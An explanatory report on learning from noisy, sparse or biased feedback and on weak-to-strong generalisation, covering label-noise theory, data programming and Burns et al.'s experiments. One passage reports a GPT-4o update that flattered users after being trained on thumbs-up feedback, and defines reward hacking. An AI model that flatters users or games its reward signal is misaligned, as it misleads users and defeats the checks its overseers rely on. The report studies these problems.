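# Weak supervision and weak-to-strong generalisation: can learning from imperfect feedback reach general competence?

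## What is imperfect feedback, and what would it mean for it to be enough?

Weak supervision is the practice of training a machine-learning model on feedback that is wrong, rare or biased. Suppose a grader answers thousands of multiple-choice questions and gets 70% right. A developer trains a model on the grader's answers, with no other information about the task, then tests it on new questions with a reliable answer key. The model gets 80% right. Researchers regularly find results like this. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) started with a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, that averaged 52.6% on five sets of multiple-choice questions. They trained a fresh copy on its answers, and the copy scored 59.2%.

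It is odd that a model can outperform its grader, because training only pushes the model towards the grader's answers. If the grader gets 70 out of 100 questions right and the model gets 80, the model must contradict the grader on at least ten of them. Had those ten been in the training set, training would have counted each contradiction as a mistake. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI paper that used small language models to train larger ones, found that the larger models outperformed the smaller ones in almost every setting, and conceded that it is not obvious why this should happen at all. The ordinary intuition is that it can't. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, says that in supervised learning "the teacher provides an upper limit to what the pupil can learn".

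In this report, the supervisor is whatever supplies the feedback, whether a person, a rule, a program or another model, and the student is the model that learns from it. The ground truth is the set of correct answers, which are not available to the student during this kind of training. A weak label is an unreliable supervisor's answer used as a training target.

"Weak supervision" has more than one meaning. Some writers use it as another name for semi-supervised learning, in which only a few examples are labelled. *From Weakly Supervised Learning to Biquality Learning* (2020) uses it more broadly, to cover missing labels, inaccurate labels, and labels for a proxy of what the model should predict. This broader sense is the useful one for language models, and it can also include rewards, which are scores rather than labels.

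Imperfect feedback matters in practice because some work is too hard for people to judge reliably. Burns and colleagues imagine an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, where no reviewer could reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. If training needed correct feedback, it would stop working at about the point where people could no longer check the work.

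### How language models receive feedback

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text. Nobody needs to grade its predictions, because the text itself supplies the targets. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but does not reliably apply it on request. That knowledge matters a great deal for weak supervision, because the student in most modern experiments is a pretrained model and may already have knowledge that its supervisor lacks.

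Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more selective body of data. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies inputs with the desired outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce those outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or program gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to supply a good answer or know how to write one, as long as a person or program can recognise one.

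In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human annotators compare two or more answers to the same request and pick the one they think is better. The developer then trains a reward model to predict those choices and uses its predictions as the reward when training the assistant. The reward can be wrong because the annotators chose badly or because the reward model predicts their choices badly.

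Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program or model that marks an output right or wrong. The verifier may compare a final answer with an answer key, or run code against a set of tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, describes a common recipe in which the model being trained samples a group of answers to one question and the verifier gives each a 1 or a 0. Training then favours the answers that scored above the group's average.

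Verifiers are less exact than their reputation suggests. A checker that compares strings will reject "0.5" when its answer key has "1/2". *Rate or Fate?* (2026) notes that unit tests cover only a few corner cases, reference labels contain mistakes, and language models acting as judges are noisy and can be manipulated.

### Noisy, sparse and biased

Feedback is noisy when it contains random errors. Gupta and Joshi, following earlier work, call an error random if, given the correct verdict, it does not depend on the question or the answer. An annotator who occasionally clicks the wrong button makes this kind of error.

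Human preference data look very noisy. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports an agreement rate of 76% in OpenAI's data, among annotators the company had screened for agreement, and 63% in Anthropic's. Random choices between two options would agree 50% of the time. Suppose every comparison has one right answer and two annotators are each right with probability $p$, independently of one another. They agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so 63% agreement corresponds to annotators who are right about 75% of the time, and 76% agreement to annotators who are right about 86% of the time, which makes the grader in the opening example plausible.

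But that conclusion depends heavily on the independence assumption, which is probably false. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two RLHF datasets and found that annotators' inconsistency leaned in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, whereas pure noise would mostly have cancelled out. Disagreement between annotators therefore can't by itself measure random error, and some comparisons may have no right answer.

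Feedback is sparse when there is little of it for the amount of work done. A coding model may write hundreds of lines and receive a single pass or fail. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) points out that such a result doesn't show where the program went wrong or why. *Learning to Play* describes the same difficulty in games, where it is known as the credit assignment problem. The only reward comes with the final position, so the learner has to work out which of its many moves earned it.

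Information theory makes the shortage measurable. If a model passes with probability $p$, one pass-or-fail mark carries

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That comes to one bit when half of all attempts pass, about 0.08 bits when one in a hundred passes, and zero when none does. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) accordingly bounds the useful information from $k$ sampled answers at $k$ bits per prompt. The length of the work makes no difference to this bound, whereas feedback on every token (a word or piece of a word) grows with the length of the text, a contrast that *SRPO* (2026) uses to argue for the denser kind. Sparse feedback may be perfectly accurate, though. Its cost is that the student needs many attempts, and it learns nothing from the verifier on problems where every attempt in a group fails.

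Biased feedback contains systematic errors, which recur in recognisable kinds of case. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two in preference data: annotators favour longer answers because they look more helpful, and they favour fluent answers that happen to be wrong. A student can learn these errors because they follow a pattern, unlike random noise such as misclicks. A preference for longer answers is often easier to learn than a preference for correct ones.

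In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update three days later because the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and it acknowledged, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that its changes had weakened the main reward signal. A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer at that moment. Many people like agreement, so rewarding thumbs-ups can favour answers that agree with the user. Researchers use the term reward hacking when a model scores well on a signal without doing what the signal's designers wanted to measure. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive mathematical conditions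 under which the reward goes up while correctness goes down.

Real feedback usually has several faults at once. A set of unit tests returns one bit for a whole program (sparse), always passes programs that fail only on inputs the tests leave out (biased), and may give a different result on a slow machine (noisy). It is still useful to distinguish these faults, because more data of the same kind can average out noise and make up for sparseness but does not reduce bias.

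### What the student could already do

A student model can improve through elicitation, training that brings out an ability it has from pretraining, or through acquisition, training that gives it an ability it did not have before. Burns and colleagues aimed for elicitation. They thought a weak supervisor did not need to teach a strong model anything, only to get it to apply what it already knew.

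The line between eliciting a capability and creating one is hard to draw, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to nearly any text and so can, in principle, produce almost anything. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) proposes a practical criterion based on what the model can produce with a finite amount of sampling and search. The paper calls behaviour within that range accessible. It defines elicitation as training that makes accessible behaviour more reliable, and creation as training that extends the range.

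Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For independent samples it equals $1-(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the chance that a single answer is correct. If a base model solves a certain kind of problem on 1% of tries, it has a $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred tries. If training then raises its success rate on a single try to 60%, that score has risen sixtyfold, but the model may still only be producing answers it could already reach with repeated sampling. Li and Liu conclude that a better score is never enough to show a new ability. Researchers still dispute how often reinforcement learning does more than make existing abilities more reliable.

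### General competence

Definitions of generality use different criteria. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts one scheme that requires a minimum level of performance across tasks with another based on the number and diversity of tasks an agent has mastered. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires artificial general intelligence to have both breadth and depth, at least matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on a similar pairing of high capability and high generality.

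As a standard for weak supervision, general competence means reliable, skilled performance on many kinds of task, *including kinds that received no direct feedback*. This standard can be less demanding than human parity, but it includes a requirement that these definitions leave out, which is competence on tasks without direct feedback. Without that requirement, a developer could meet the standard by collecting feedback on one task after another, which would show only that narrow training works repeatedly. The standard also requires reliability because an average over many tests hides uneven performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current abilities "jagged" because the same system does well on difficult benchmarks and fails at some basic tasks.

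### Four tests

Whether imperfect feedback is enough depends on what it is supposed to be enough for. There are four tests to apply, in rising order of ambition:

1. The supervisor test: the student scores higher than its supervisor, measured against the ground truth.
2. The ceiling test: the student scores as high as it would have if it had trained on the ground truth. That score is its strong ceiling.
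3. The acquisition test: the student gains abilities that it lacked before the training.
4. The transfer test: the student's competence extends to tasks on which it received no feedback.

Burns and colleagues link the first two with a measure called performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weakly supervised student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

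It is 0 when the student only matches its supervisor and 1 when the student reaches the ceiling. Any value above 0 passes the supervisor test, even if the student barely outperforms its supervisor. Their students typically recovered about a tenth of the gap when predicting human preferences.

A student can even pass the supervisor test before training begins. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also used Qwen3-0.6B, which scored 52.6%, to teach the much larger Qwen3-8B. The larger model scored 77.3% with no training, 83.8% after training on the weak labels and 85.2% after training on the ground truth. The PGR is 96%, but the untrained student was already at 76% on the same scale. Measured from the student's own starting point, as Uzunoğlu and colleagues prefer, the weak labels produced 82% of the improvement that correct labels did. That is still a good result, but it covers only the last eight points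 of the 33-point gap between the small model and the ceiling.

A student may also reach its ceiling, doing everything it is capable of, and still not beat its supervisor. This can happen when a small model learns from a much larger one. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) study students that learn from a weighted mix of several supervisors, in a linear setting where exact proofs are possible. They show that beating the mix, beating the best single supervisor and matching a student trained on clean labels are three results, none of which implies another.

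The ceiling test also can't show whether a student has acquired anything new. Burns and colleagues intend the ceiling to represent everything the strong model knows about a task, so a student can reach it by elicitation alone. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that copies of its model Claude, working to improve weak supervision, raised the PGR from the 0.23 that human researchers had reached to 0.97, with a student of about four billion parameters and a chat dataset. That result very nearly passes the test, but it is not evidence of acquisition. It also does not show that a student would reach the ceiling on other datasets, and the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* adds that the results vanished in production.

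Acquisition is difficult to establish even when the starting score is zero. In the chess experiments of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, every untrained model scored 0.0% on the puzzles. A model with that score might know no chess, but it might also have found the move if given a thousand attempts, or have given its answer in the wrong form. A student that did learn chess this way might have learned only chess. Training on one kind of task could also bring out a dormant skill that is useful for many others, so a student could pass the transfer test without acquiring anything new.

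Training can also make a model worse at tasks that weren't rewarded. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, was trained against a noisy verifier with no correction for the noise. Its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9. The transfer test therefore requires scores on the unrewarded tasks from both before and after training.

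## How can a model become more accurate than the labels it learned from?

A student can outperform its supervisor when the supervisor's correct answers are easier to learn than its mistakes. The simplest case has two classes, 0 and 1, and a labeller who knows the right answer but writes down the wrong one with probability $r$, regardless of the input.

### Random errors

Let $\eta(x)$ be the chance that the true label of a case $x$ is 1. The student sees a 1 either because the true label is 1 and the labeller copied it correctly, or because the true label is 0 and the labeller slipped. The chance of seeing a 1 is therefore

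$$\tilde\eta(x) = (1-r)\,\eta(x) + r\,(1-\eta(x)) = (1-2r)\,\eta(x) + r.$$

The best classifier predicts whichever label is more likely, so it switches from 0 to 1 where the chance of a 1 passes one half. Putting $\eta = 1/2$ into the formula gives $1/2$ for every value of $r$. As long as $r$ is below one half, $1-2r$ is positive, so the observed chance rises with the true one. Both therefore cross one half at the same place, and the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best classifier for the true ones. At $r = 1/2$ the observed labels are random and contain no information about the true ones.

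A student can contradict its grader and be right when the grader's errors are unpredictable. Suppose every question has a definite answer and the grader gets 30% of them wrong at random. Training penalises the student each time it contradicts the grader, but the student can't tell from a question whether the grader will get it wrong. Its best strategy on new questions is therefore to answer all of them correctly, even though it will then disagree with the grader 30% of the time.

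With more than two classes, the true label can still be the most common one when most labels are wrong. Suppose there are ten possible labels for an image, and we replace a random 80% of the labels with ones drawn at random from all ten. The true label then appears on 28% of images and each wrong label on 8%.

The price is data. Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula gives

$$\tilde\eta(x) - \tfrac12 = (1-2r)\left(\eta(x) - \tfrac12\right),$$

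so at $r = 0.4$ a lean of ten percentage points towards one label shrinks to two. Detecting a lean of size $\delta$ takes a number of samples roughly proportional to $1/\delta^2$, and noise therefore multiplies the data requirement by about $1/(1-2r)^2$. The factor is 1.6 at $r = 0.1$, about 6 at $r = 0.3$, 25 at $r = 0.4$ and 100 at $r = 0.45$. Formal results agree. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove a bound on the student's error in which the main term carries a factor of $1/(1-2r)$. For common kinds of model that term shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so holding it steady takes $1/(1-2r)^2$ times as many.

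Labellers often make one kind of mistake more than the other, and then the threshold moves. Write $\rho_+$ for the chance that a true 1 receives the label 0, and $\rho_-$ for the chance that a true 0 receives the label 1. Natarajan and colleagues show that the best classifier for the noisy labels predicts 1 only when

$$\eta(x) > \frac{1/2 - \rho_-}{1 - \rho_+ - \rho_-}.$$

A radiologist who misses 40% of tumours but never reports a false one has $\rho_+ = 0.4$ and $\rho_- = 0$, so the threshold is 0.83. A student trained on those reports would flag only the scans with at least an 83% chance of a tumour, and more reports from the same radiologist would not lower that threshold.

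This reasoning applies to the best possible classifier, which a given training method may not find. Natarajan and colleagues cite a 2010 proof that a large family of boosting methods, which combine many crude classifiers into one, performs badly under random label noise.

### Combining several poor labellers

Three labellers who are each right 70% of the time, and who err independently, can vote. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

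$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784.$$

Voting cuts the error rate from 30% to 21.6%, which by the rule above halves the number of cases the student needs, but it triples the number of labels per case. If unlabelled cases are plentiful, a developer with a fixed budget does better by labelling three times as many cases once each and relying on training to average out the errors.

The gain from voting depends on the labellers making independent mistakes. If all three learned from the same faulty handbook and make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as each labeller alone. If their answers coincide on half of the cases and are independent on the rest, the majority is right 74.2% of the time.

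Counting votes equally also wastes information when some labellers are better than others. The majority vote of one 90% labeller and two 60% labellers is right 79.2% of the time, which is worse than the best labeller alone. Weighting each vote by $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$, where $a$ is the labeller's accuracy, solves this problem if the labellers are independent. But this requires knowing each labeller's accuracy, and there are no correct labels to measure it against.

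Dawid and Skene published the classic solution in 1979. Their model jointly estimates the true answers and each labeller's error rates. The procedure can start with the majority vote as a provisional answer key. It scores each labeller against that key, recomputes the key with more weight on labellers who scored better, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

It may seem circular to grade labellers against a key made from their own answers, but the pattern of agreement between independent labellers really does contain the missing information. In the last example, the 90% labeller agrees with each of the others on 58% of cases, and those two agree with each other on 52%. For independent labellers with accuracies $a$ and $b$, the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement equals $(2a-1)(2b-1)$, which is 0.16 for the first two pairs and 0.04 for the third. Then

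$$(2a_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{0.16 \times 0.16}{0.04} = 0.64,$$

so $a_1 = 0.9$. Nobody has looked at a correct answer. The calculation does assume that the labellers are better than chance, since three labellers who were wrong equally often would agree at the same rates.

*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) extended this idea from people to small programs. An expert writes labelling functions, each of which labels some cases and abstains on the others. *The Lean Data Scientist* (2022) gives the example of a spam filter with three such functions, each of which would be a poor filter on its own. One marks an email as spam if it contains a link, another marks it as spam if it asks for a money transfer, and the third marks it as legitimate if the sender is in the user's contacts.

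In the basic model, function $i$ gives a label with probability $\beta_i$ and, when it does, is right with probability $\alpha_i$. A computer applies the functions to a large unlabelled collection and finds the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed votes most probable. For independent functions this is equivalent to the standard model of human labellers. Each case then gets a probability instead of a hard label. Suppose the link rule is right 70% of the time, the money rule 80% and the contacts rule 90%, and all three apply to one email. If spam and legitimate mail are equally common, the odds of spam are

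$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 1.04,$$

or about 51%. A majority vote would have called it spam without reservation. Finally, the student trains on the probabilities, with a loss that averages the penalty for each possible label, so an email at 51% barely pushes the student either way.

Ratner and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the student's error falls with the number of unlabelled examples at the same rate as it normally would with hand-labelled ones. This is relevant to the ceiling test because the theorem compares the student with the best model of its kind. They assume, among other things, that once the votes are known, the features of a case give no further information about its true label. If that holds, the student can at most match the best combination of the votes.

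In practice, student models do get some cases right that their labelling functions miss. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) built data programming into a complete system and tested it on several tasks, including finding side effects of chemicals in medical papers. One sentence described a patient whose myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, showed up as weakness after a dose of magnesium. All 33 labelling functions abstained on it, but the neural network trained on their output correctly identified the link. The network's training sentences had contained other features alongside the ones the labelling functions used. Across six applications, Snorkel's predictive performance was on average 132% better than that of earlier heuristic methods and within 3.6% of what large hand-labelled training sets achieved.

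Estimating each labelling function's accuracy helped only modestly, improving the training labels by between 0.1 and 7 percentage points over a plain majority vote in the five applications where Ratner and colleagues measured it. The gain is small when few functions vote on each case, because there is little conflict to resolve, and when very many vote, because the majority is usually right.

Estimating accuracy from agreement can go badly wrong when the labelling functions are not independent. Ratner and colleagues describe ten functions, of which five are independent and 99% accurate, while the other five always vote alike and are right half the time. A model that assumes all ten are independent estimates that the five identical functions are 100% accurate and the five good ones 50%, because perfect agreement between independent sources would be overwhelming evidence of accuracy. Snorkel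 therefore looks for functions that vote alike more often than their accuracies would explain and includes those dependencies in the model.

### Correcting, filtering and stopping early

One remedy for known error rates is to change the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. Let $\ell(y)$ be the ordinary penalty when the label is $y$, and $\ell(-y)$ the penalty had it been the other one. For equal flip rates, the corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues is

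$$\tilde\ell(y) = \frac{(1-r)\,\ell(y) - r\,\ell(-y)}{1-2r}.$$

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the penalty that the true label would have given. A similar formula handles unequal error rates, so it would correct for the radiologist's shifted threshold. Dividing by $1-2r$ makes individual penalties larger and more variable, so more data is again needed. On an artificial dataset, the corrected methods classified over 88% of cases correctly after the experimenters had corrupted 40% of the training labels. However, someone must supply or tune the error rates, and a single pair of rates cannot describe a labeller who is more careful with some kinds of case than others.

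Another approach is to throw out the labels that look wrong. *Vision-Language Models are Strong Noisy Label Detectors* (2024) uses a model pretrained on images and text to select the examples whose labels look right, then trains a classifier on those alone. Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, grade individual steps of reasoning about biology, for which expert labels are too expensive. They check whether several automated judges agree on a step, and whether the judges also agree on the 20 most similar steps. Their method samples evenly from all four combinations of high and low agreement on these two checks, because many of the steps with the most agreement are trivial. Filters like these can remove idiosyncratic mistakes, but not mistakes that all the judges share, because those look the same as confident, correct labels.

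Early stopping limits how long the student trains, which matters because neural networks can memorise labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. Their network still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but scored 9.78% on new images, which is about chance. A larger network learned 95.2% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 categories. When the researchers corrupted only some of the labels, the networks again fitted all of them perfectly, and their accuracy on new images fell steadily as the noise increased. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why these results were a problem for the classical theory. A network limited to simple patterns would have failed to fit random labels,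 so such a limit cannot be what makes networks generalise, and by the same reasoning it cannot protect them from noise.

Networks learn some patterns before others, though. In *Weaker Than You Think* (2023), Zhu, Shen and colleagues trained versions of the language model RoBERTa on weak labels and tracked their accuracy on both the weak labels and the true ones. Versions pretrained on only one or ten million words fitted the weak labels fastest and struggled to outperform them at any point in training. Early in training, the standard version, pretrained on far more text, predicted the true labels better than the weak labels it was training on. Further training moved its predictions towards the weak labels. A developer who stops training during that early phase gets a model that is more accurate than the labels it learned from. Pretraining seems to make the real regularities of language easier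 to learn than the labeller's crude rules.

### Errors that a student can learn

Suppose a grader is right about every question except those with a double negative, one tenth of the total, which it always gets wrong. The flip rate now depends on the case, and the formula becomes

$$\tilde\eta(x) = (1-2r(x))\,\eta(x) + r(x).$$

For double negatives $r(x) = 1$, so $\tilde\eta(x) = 1-\eta(x)$ and the best classifier for the labels is wrong every time on those questions. A flexible student therefore levels off at about 90% accuracy, and more labels from the same grader only reinforce the mistake. If a grader instead makes errors on a random tenth of questions, the labels are also 90% accurate, but the student can approach 100%. Label accuracy alone is therefore not enough to predict the student's accuracy.

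Some systematic errors are harmless for a student with enough data. If the first grader got double negatives wrong only 40% of the time, most of the labels on them would still be right, and the student could learn the right answer. The student is likely to learn the wrong answer when wrong labels outnumber right ones in a kind of case it can recognise. The usual remedies do little about this. If several graders share a blind spot, a majority vote will keep their wrong labels, and so will a filter that selects examples on which they agree. Correcting the loss for an average error rate of 10% doesn't help with cases where more than half the labels are wrong.

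Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) reach a related result in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, using a probabilistic model of language-model training. Training directly on weak labels leaves an error that cannot be reduced, and so does having a model refine the labels first. An idealised procedure does better, but some of those they consider would take an impractical amount of computation.

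### How much of the gain comes from clean labels?

Most methods for learning from noisy labels have settings, such as when to stop training. Researchers usually choose these by checking the student against a validation set with correct labels. Zhu and colleagues asked what would happen if developers trained on those correct labels instead. They compared five weak-supervision methods on eight English-language datasets, with tasks such as sorting news by topic and finding names in text.

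Every method produced students that beat the weak labels when a clean validation set was available, but the advantage disappeared without one. Choosing the settings with a weakly labelled validation set worked no better than picking them at random. When Zhu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the clean validation set alone, it beat all the weak-supervision methods in almost every case. For most of the classification tasks, about ten clean examples per class were enough to beat one of the best methods. The hardest name-finding dataset required 400 clean sentences, only 0.3% of the number of weakly labelled ones.

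Zhu and colleagues got better results by training first on the weak labels and then on the clean ones. This simple method matched or beat the sophisticated methods, even when those were also trained further on the clean labels. But with 50 clean examples per class (or 500 sentences for the name-finding tasks), the weak labels improved performance by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

That is a serious objection to much earlier work, since a method that needs clean labels should at least beat training directly on them. It is less decisive against weak supervision in general. Zhu and colleagues note that their weak labels often came from simple rules, and that strong pretrained models exist for English but not for every language.

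Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, reproduced the result but argued that the datasets were too easy. They measured how many clean labels a student needs before adding weak labels stops helping. On four of six older datasets, it needed fewer than 200. On two harder tasks, sorting bank customers' queries into 77 types and Amazon reviews into 31 categories, it needed more than 1,000. On a task about how chemicals and proteins interact, adding weak labels to 100 clean ones raised accuracy from 50.4% to 62.5%. With all 1,607 clean labels, adding weak labels raised it from 81.6% to 82.0%.

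Part of the disagreement comes from comparing total labels with labels per class. A thousand labels spread over 77 types is only 13 per type, close to the ten per class in the earlier study. On the chemistry task, however, which has ten classes, the weak labels stayed useful up to about 160 clean examples per class. That limit was about 80 before the researchers, with help from a neuroscience PhD student, rewrote some of the labelling functions and raised their precision from 55% to 63%. Both limits are for the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. The rewriting made a smaller difference on accuracy. The method of combining the rules also mattered. Of the four methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, majority vote and the 1979 Dawid–Skene model did best, ahead of Snorkel's. On a task of finding unfair clauses in websites' terms of service, with 200 clean labels, F1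 was 0.582 with majority vote and 0.352 with the worst of the four, barely better than the 0.347 from the clean labels alone. The researchers also used clean data to write the rules, inspecting about 250 labelled examples for the Amazon task.

Other recent work also keeps some clean labels. *From Weak Labels to Strong Results* (2025) applies the two-phase recipe to speech recognition, training first on 5,000 hours of noisy classroom transcripts and then on a small accurate set. *A Novel Technique for Robust Training of Deep Networks* (2025) tested its training strategy on remote-sensing images, with clean labels for a tenth of the training data. The strategy did poorly with a noise-resistant loss when the clean images were used only to estimate the labellers' error rates, not for the final training.

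*CAVA* (2026) gives a case in which clean labels were more useful for judging other training data than as training data themselves. It learns from labels that name a class an image does *not* belong to, and uses 2,000 correctly labelled images to judge which of the others are worth training on. This reached 87.91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, far above a network trained from scratch. Some of that margin probably comes from CLIP, a model already pretrained on images and text, which supplied the image features.

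Zhu and colleagues also tested which clean labels help most in the second phase by varying the share that matched the weak labels. Students did best when about half matched, and much worse when more than 70% did. On most datasets, students still did well when every clean label contradicted the weak one. A clean label that repeats the weak label does nothing to correct the supervisor's bias, and may reinforce it.

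## What happens when a weak model teaches a stronger one?

In December 2023, Burns and colleagues used a small language model instead of hand-written rules as the supervisor, and trained a much larger model on its answers. They introduced the term weak-to-strong generalisation for the case where the larger model ends up more accurate than the smaller one. Researchers had often trained one model on another's labels before, but the student was rarely much more capable than its teacher. In the two exceptions that Burns and colleagues discuss, the students also had access to correct labels.

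No broadly superhuman model existed at the time for people to supervise, so the experiment used a small model in place of the people. Burns and colleagues released their code, and OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for related research. Many other groups have since repeated and varied the experiment.

### The three training runs

In one of the tasks, a model judges whether a proposed answer to a school science question is correct. The experimenters split the questions in half and fine-tune a small pretrained model, the supervisor, on the first half with correct labels. The supervisor then labels the second half with probabilities, which also record its confidence. The experimenters fine-tune a large pretrained model on those labels to produce the student, and fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. They then score all three models on the same test against the ground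 truth. The score of the large model trained on correct labels is the strong ceiling.

The supervisor in this design is well trained but makes mistakes because it is small. These mistakes tend to fall on questions that are hard for a small model, and they do not average out as misclicks do.

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%. Then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{75 - 60}{80 - 60} = 0.75,$$

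so the student has closed three quarters of the gap. Burns and colleagues usually give PGR as a percentage, here 75%.

PGR becomes unstable when the gap is small, and meaningless when it is negative. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), the supervisor, Mistral-7B, scored 0.894 on a test of commonsense reasoning, while the supposedly stronger Llama3-8B scored 0.891 after training on the ground truth. A student that scored 0.900 would have beaten both, but its PGR would have been −2.

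### Results in three settings

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest with about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. They first trained students naively on three kinds of task, using the weak labels and no special method.

The first was a set of 22 standard language benchmarks, covering ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and other subjects. The researchers made every question yes-or-no, so guessing scores 50%. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was very weak, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap with a supervisor at roughly the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The share recovered rose with the size of the student, even though a larger student has a higher ceiling and therefore a larger gap to close.

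In the second task, chess, the model read the moves of a game as text and had to write the best next move. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and labelled another 50,000 for the student. Recovery could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. For a given supervisor, recovery fell as the student grew, whereas on the language tasks it rose.

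The chess results also show how a positive PGR can mislead. The pretraining data included games between fairly strong players (rated at least 1800), so the models could solve some puzzles without any fine-tuning. Some students trained by much weaker supervisors scored lower than the same model did without fine-tuning. Such a student may still beat its supervisor, which makes its PGR positive even though fine-tuning lowered its score.

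The third task was reward modelling, using the human preference data that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. This is the most discouraging result in the paper, because reward modelling is the one task of the three that developers use to align their models. It is also the hardest result to interpret, because the "ground truth" is a set of choices on which annotators often disagree. Burns and colleagues did not use these reward models for reinforcement learning. They left open why students did so much better on the language tasks, but concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

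### Three ways to recover more

Burns and colleagues found a method that helped in each setting, though none helped in all three. The most effective was an extra term in the loss that rewards the student for trusting its own answers. Let $f(x)$ be the student's probability that the answer to question $x$ is yes, and $f_w(x)$ the supervisor's. Let $\hat f_t(x)$ be the student's own answer rounded to 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$, and to 0 otherwise. The confidence loss is

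$$L_{\text{conf}} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big),$$

where CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for predictions that differ from a target. This is the same as training the student towards a single blended target, $(1-\alpha) f_w(x) + \alpha \hat f_t(x)$.

Suppose the supervisor puts the chance of a yes at 30% and the student puts it at 80%, above the threshold. Ordinary training pulls the student down towards 30%. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the value used for the largest students, the target is

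$$0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825,$$

and the student keeps its opinion. The supervisor still has some influence, since a student close to the threshold may change sides.

The student could become more confident in its own mistakes. Its predictions are also unreliable at the start of training, before it has learned what the task is. Burns and colleagues therefore started with $\alpha$ at zero and raised it over the first fifth of training. They also adjusted the threshold so that half of the student's rounded answers were yes and half were no, matching the balance of the datasets.

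With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets, the student came close to its ceiling. But with smaller students, the method did slightly worse than naive training, and on some datasets it helped little or did harm. The balancing step also needs a task with only a few possible answers in known proportions, so it does not apply to writing code or prose.

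For chess, Burns and colleagues used bootstrapping, which replaces one large step with several small ones. The smallest model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labels a fresh set for the next. With two intermediate models between the first supervisor and the final student, accuracy kept rising with the size of the student instead of levelling off. In preliminary experiments, the same method gave only small improvements on the language tasks and none on reward modelling. This is roughly as expected, because recovery in those settings had not fallen as the gap between supervisor and student widened, so there was less to gain from smaller steps.

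For reward modelling, the most useful addition was training that needed no preference labels. Before training on the weak labels, the student learned to predict the text of the conversations in the dataset, including both the preferred and the rejected answers, without being told which was which. This generative fine-tuning raised recovery by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model received the same extra training. However, some of the answers may have come from people or from stronger models, in which case the student could have learned from the text what good answers look like.

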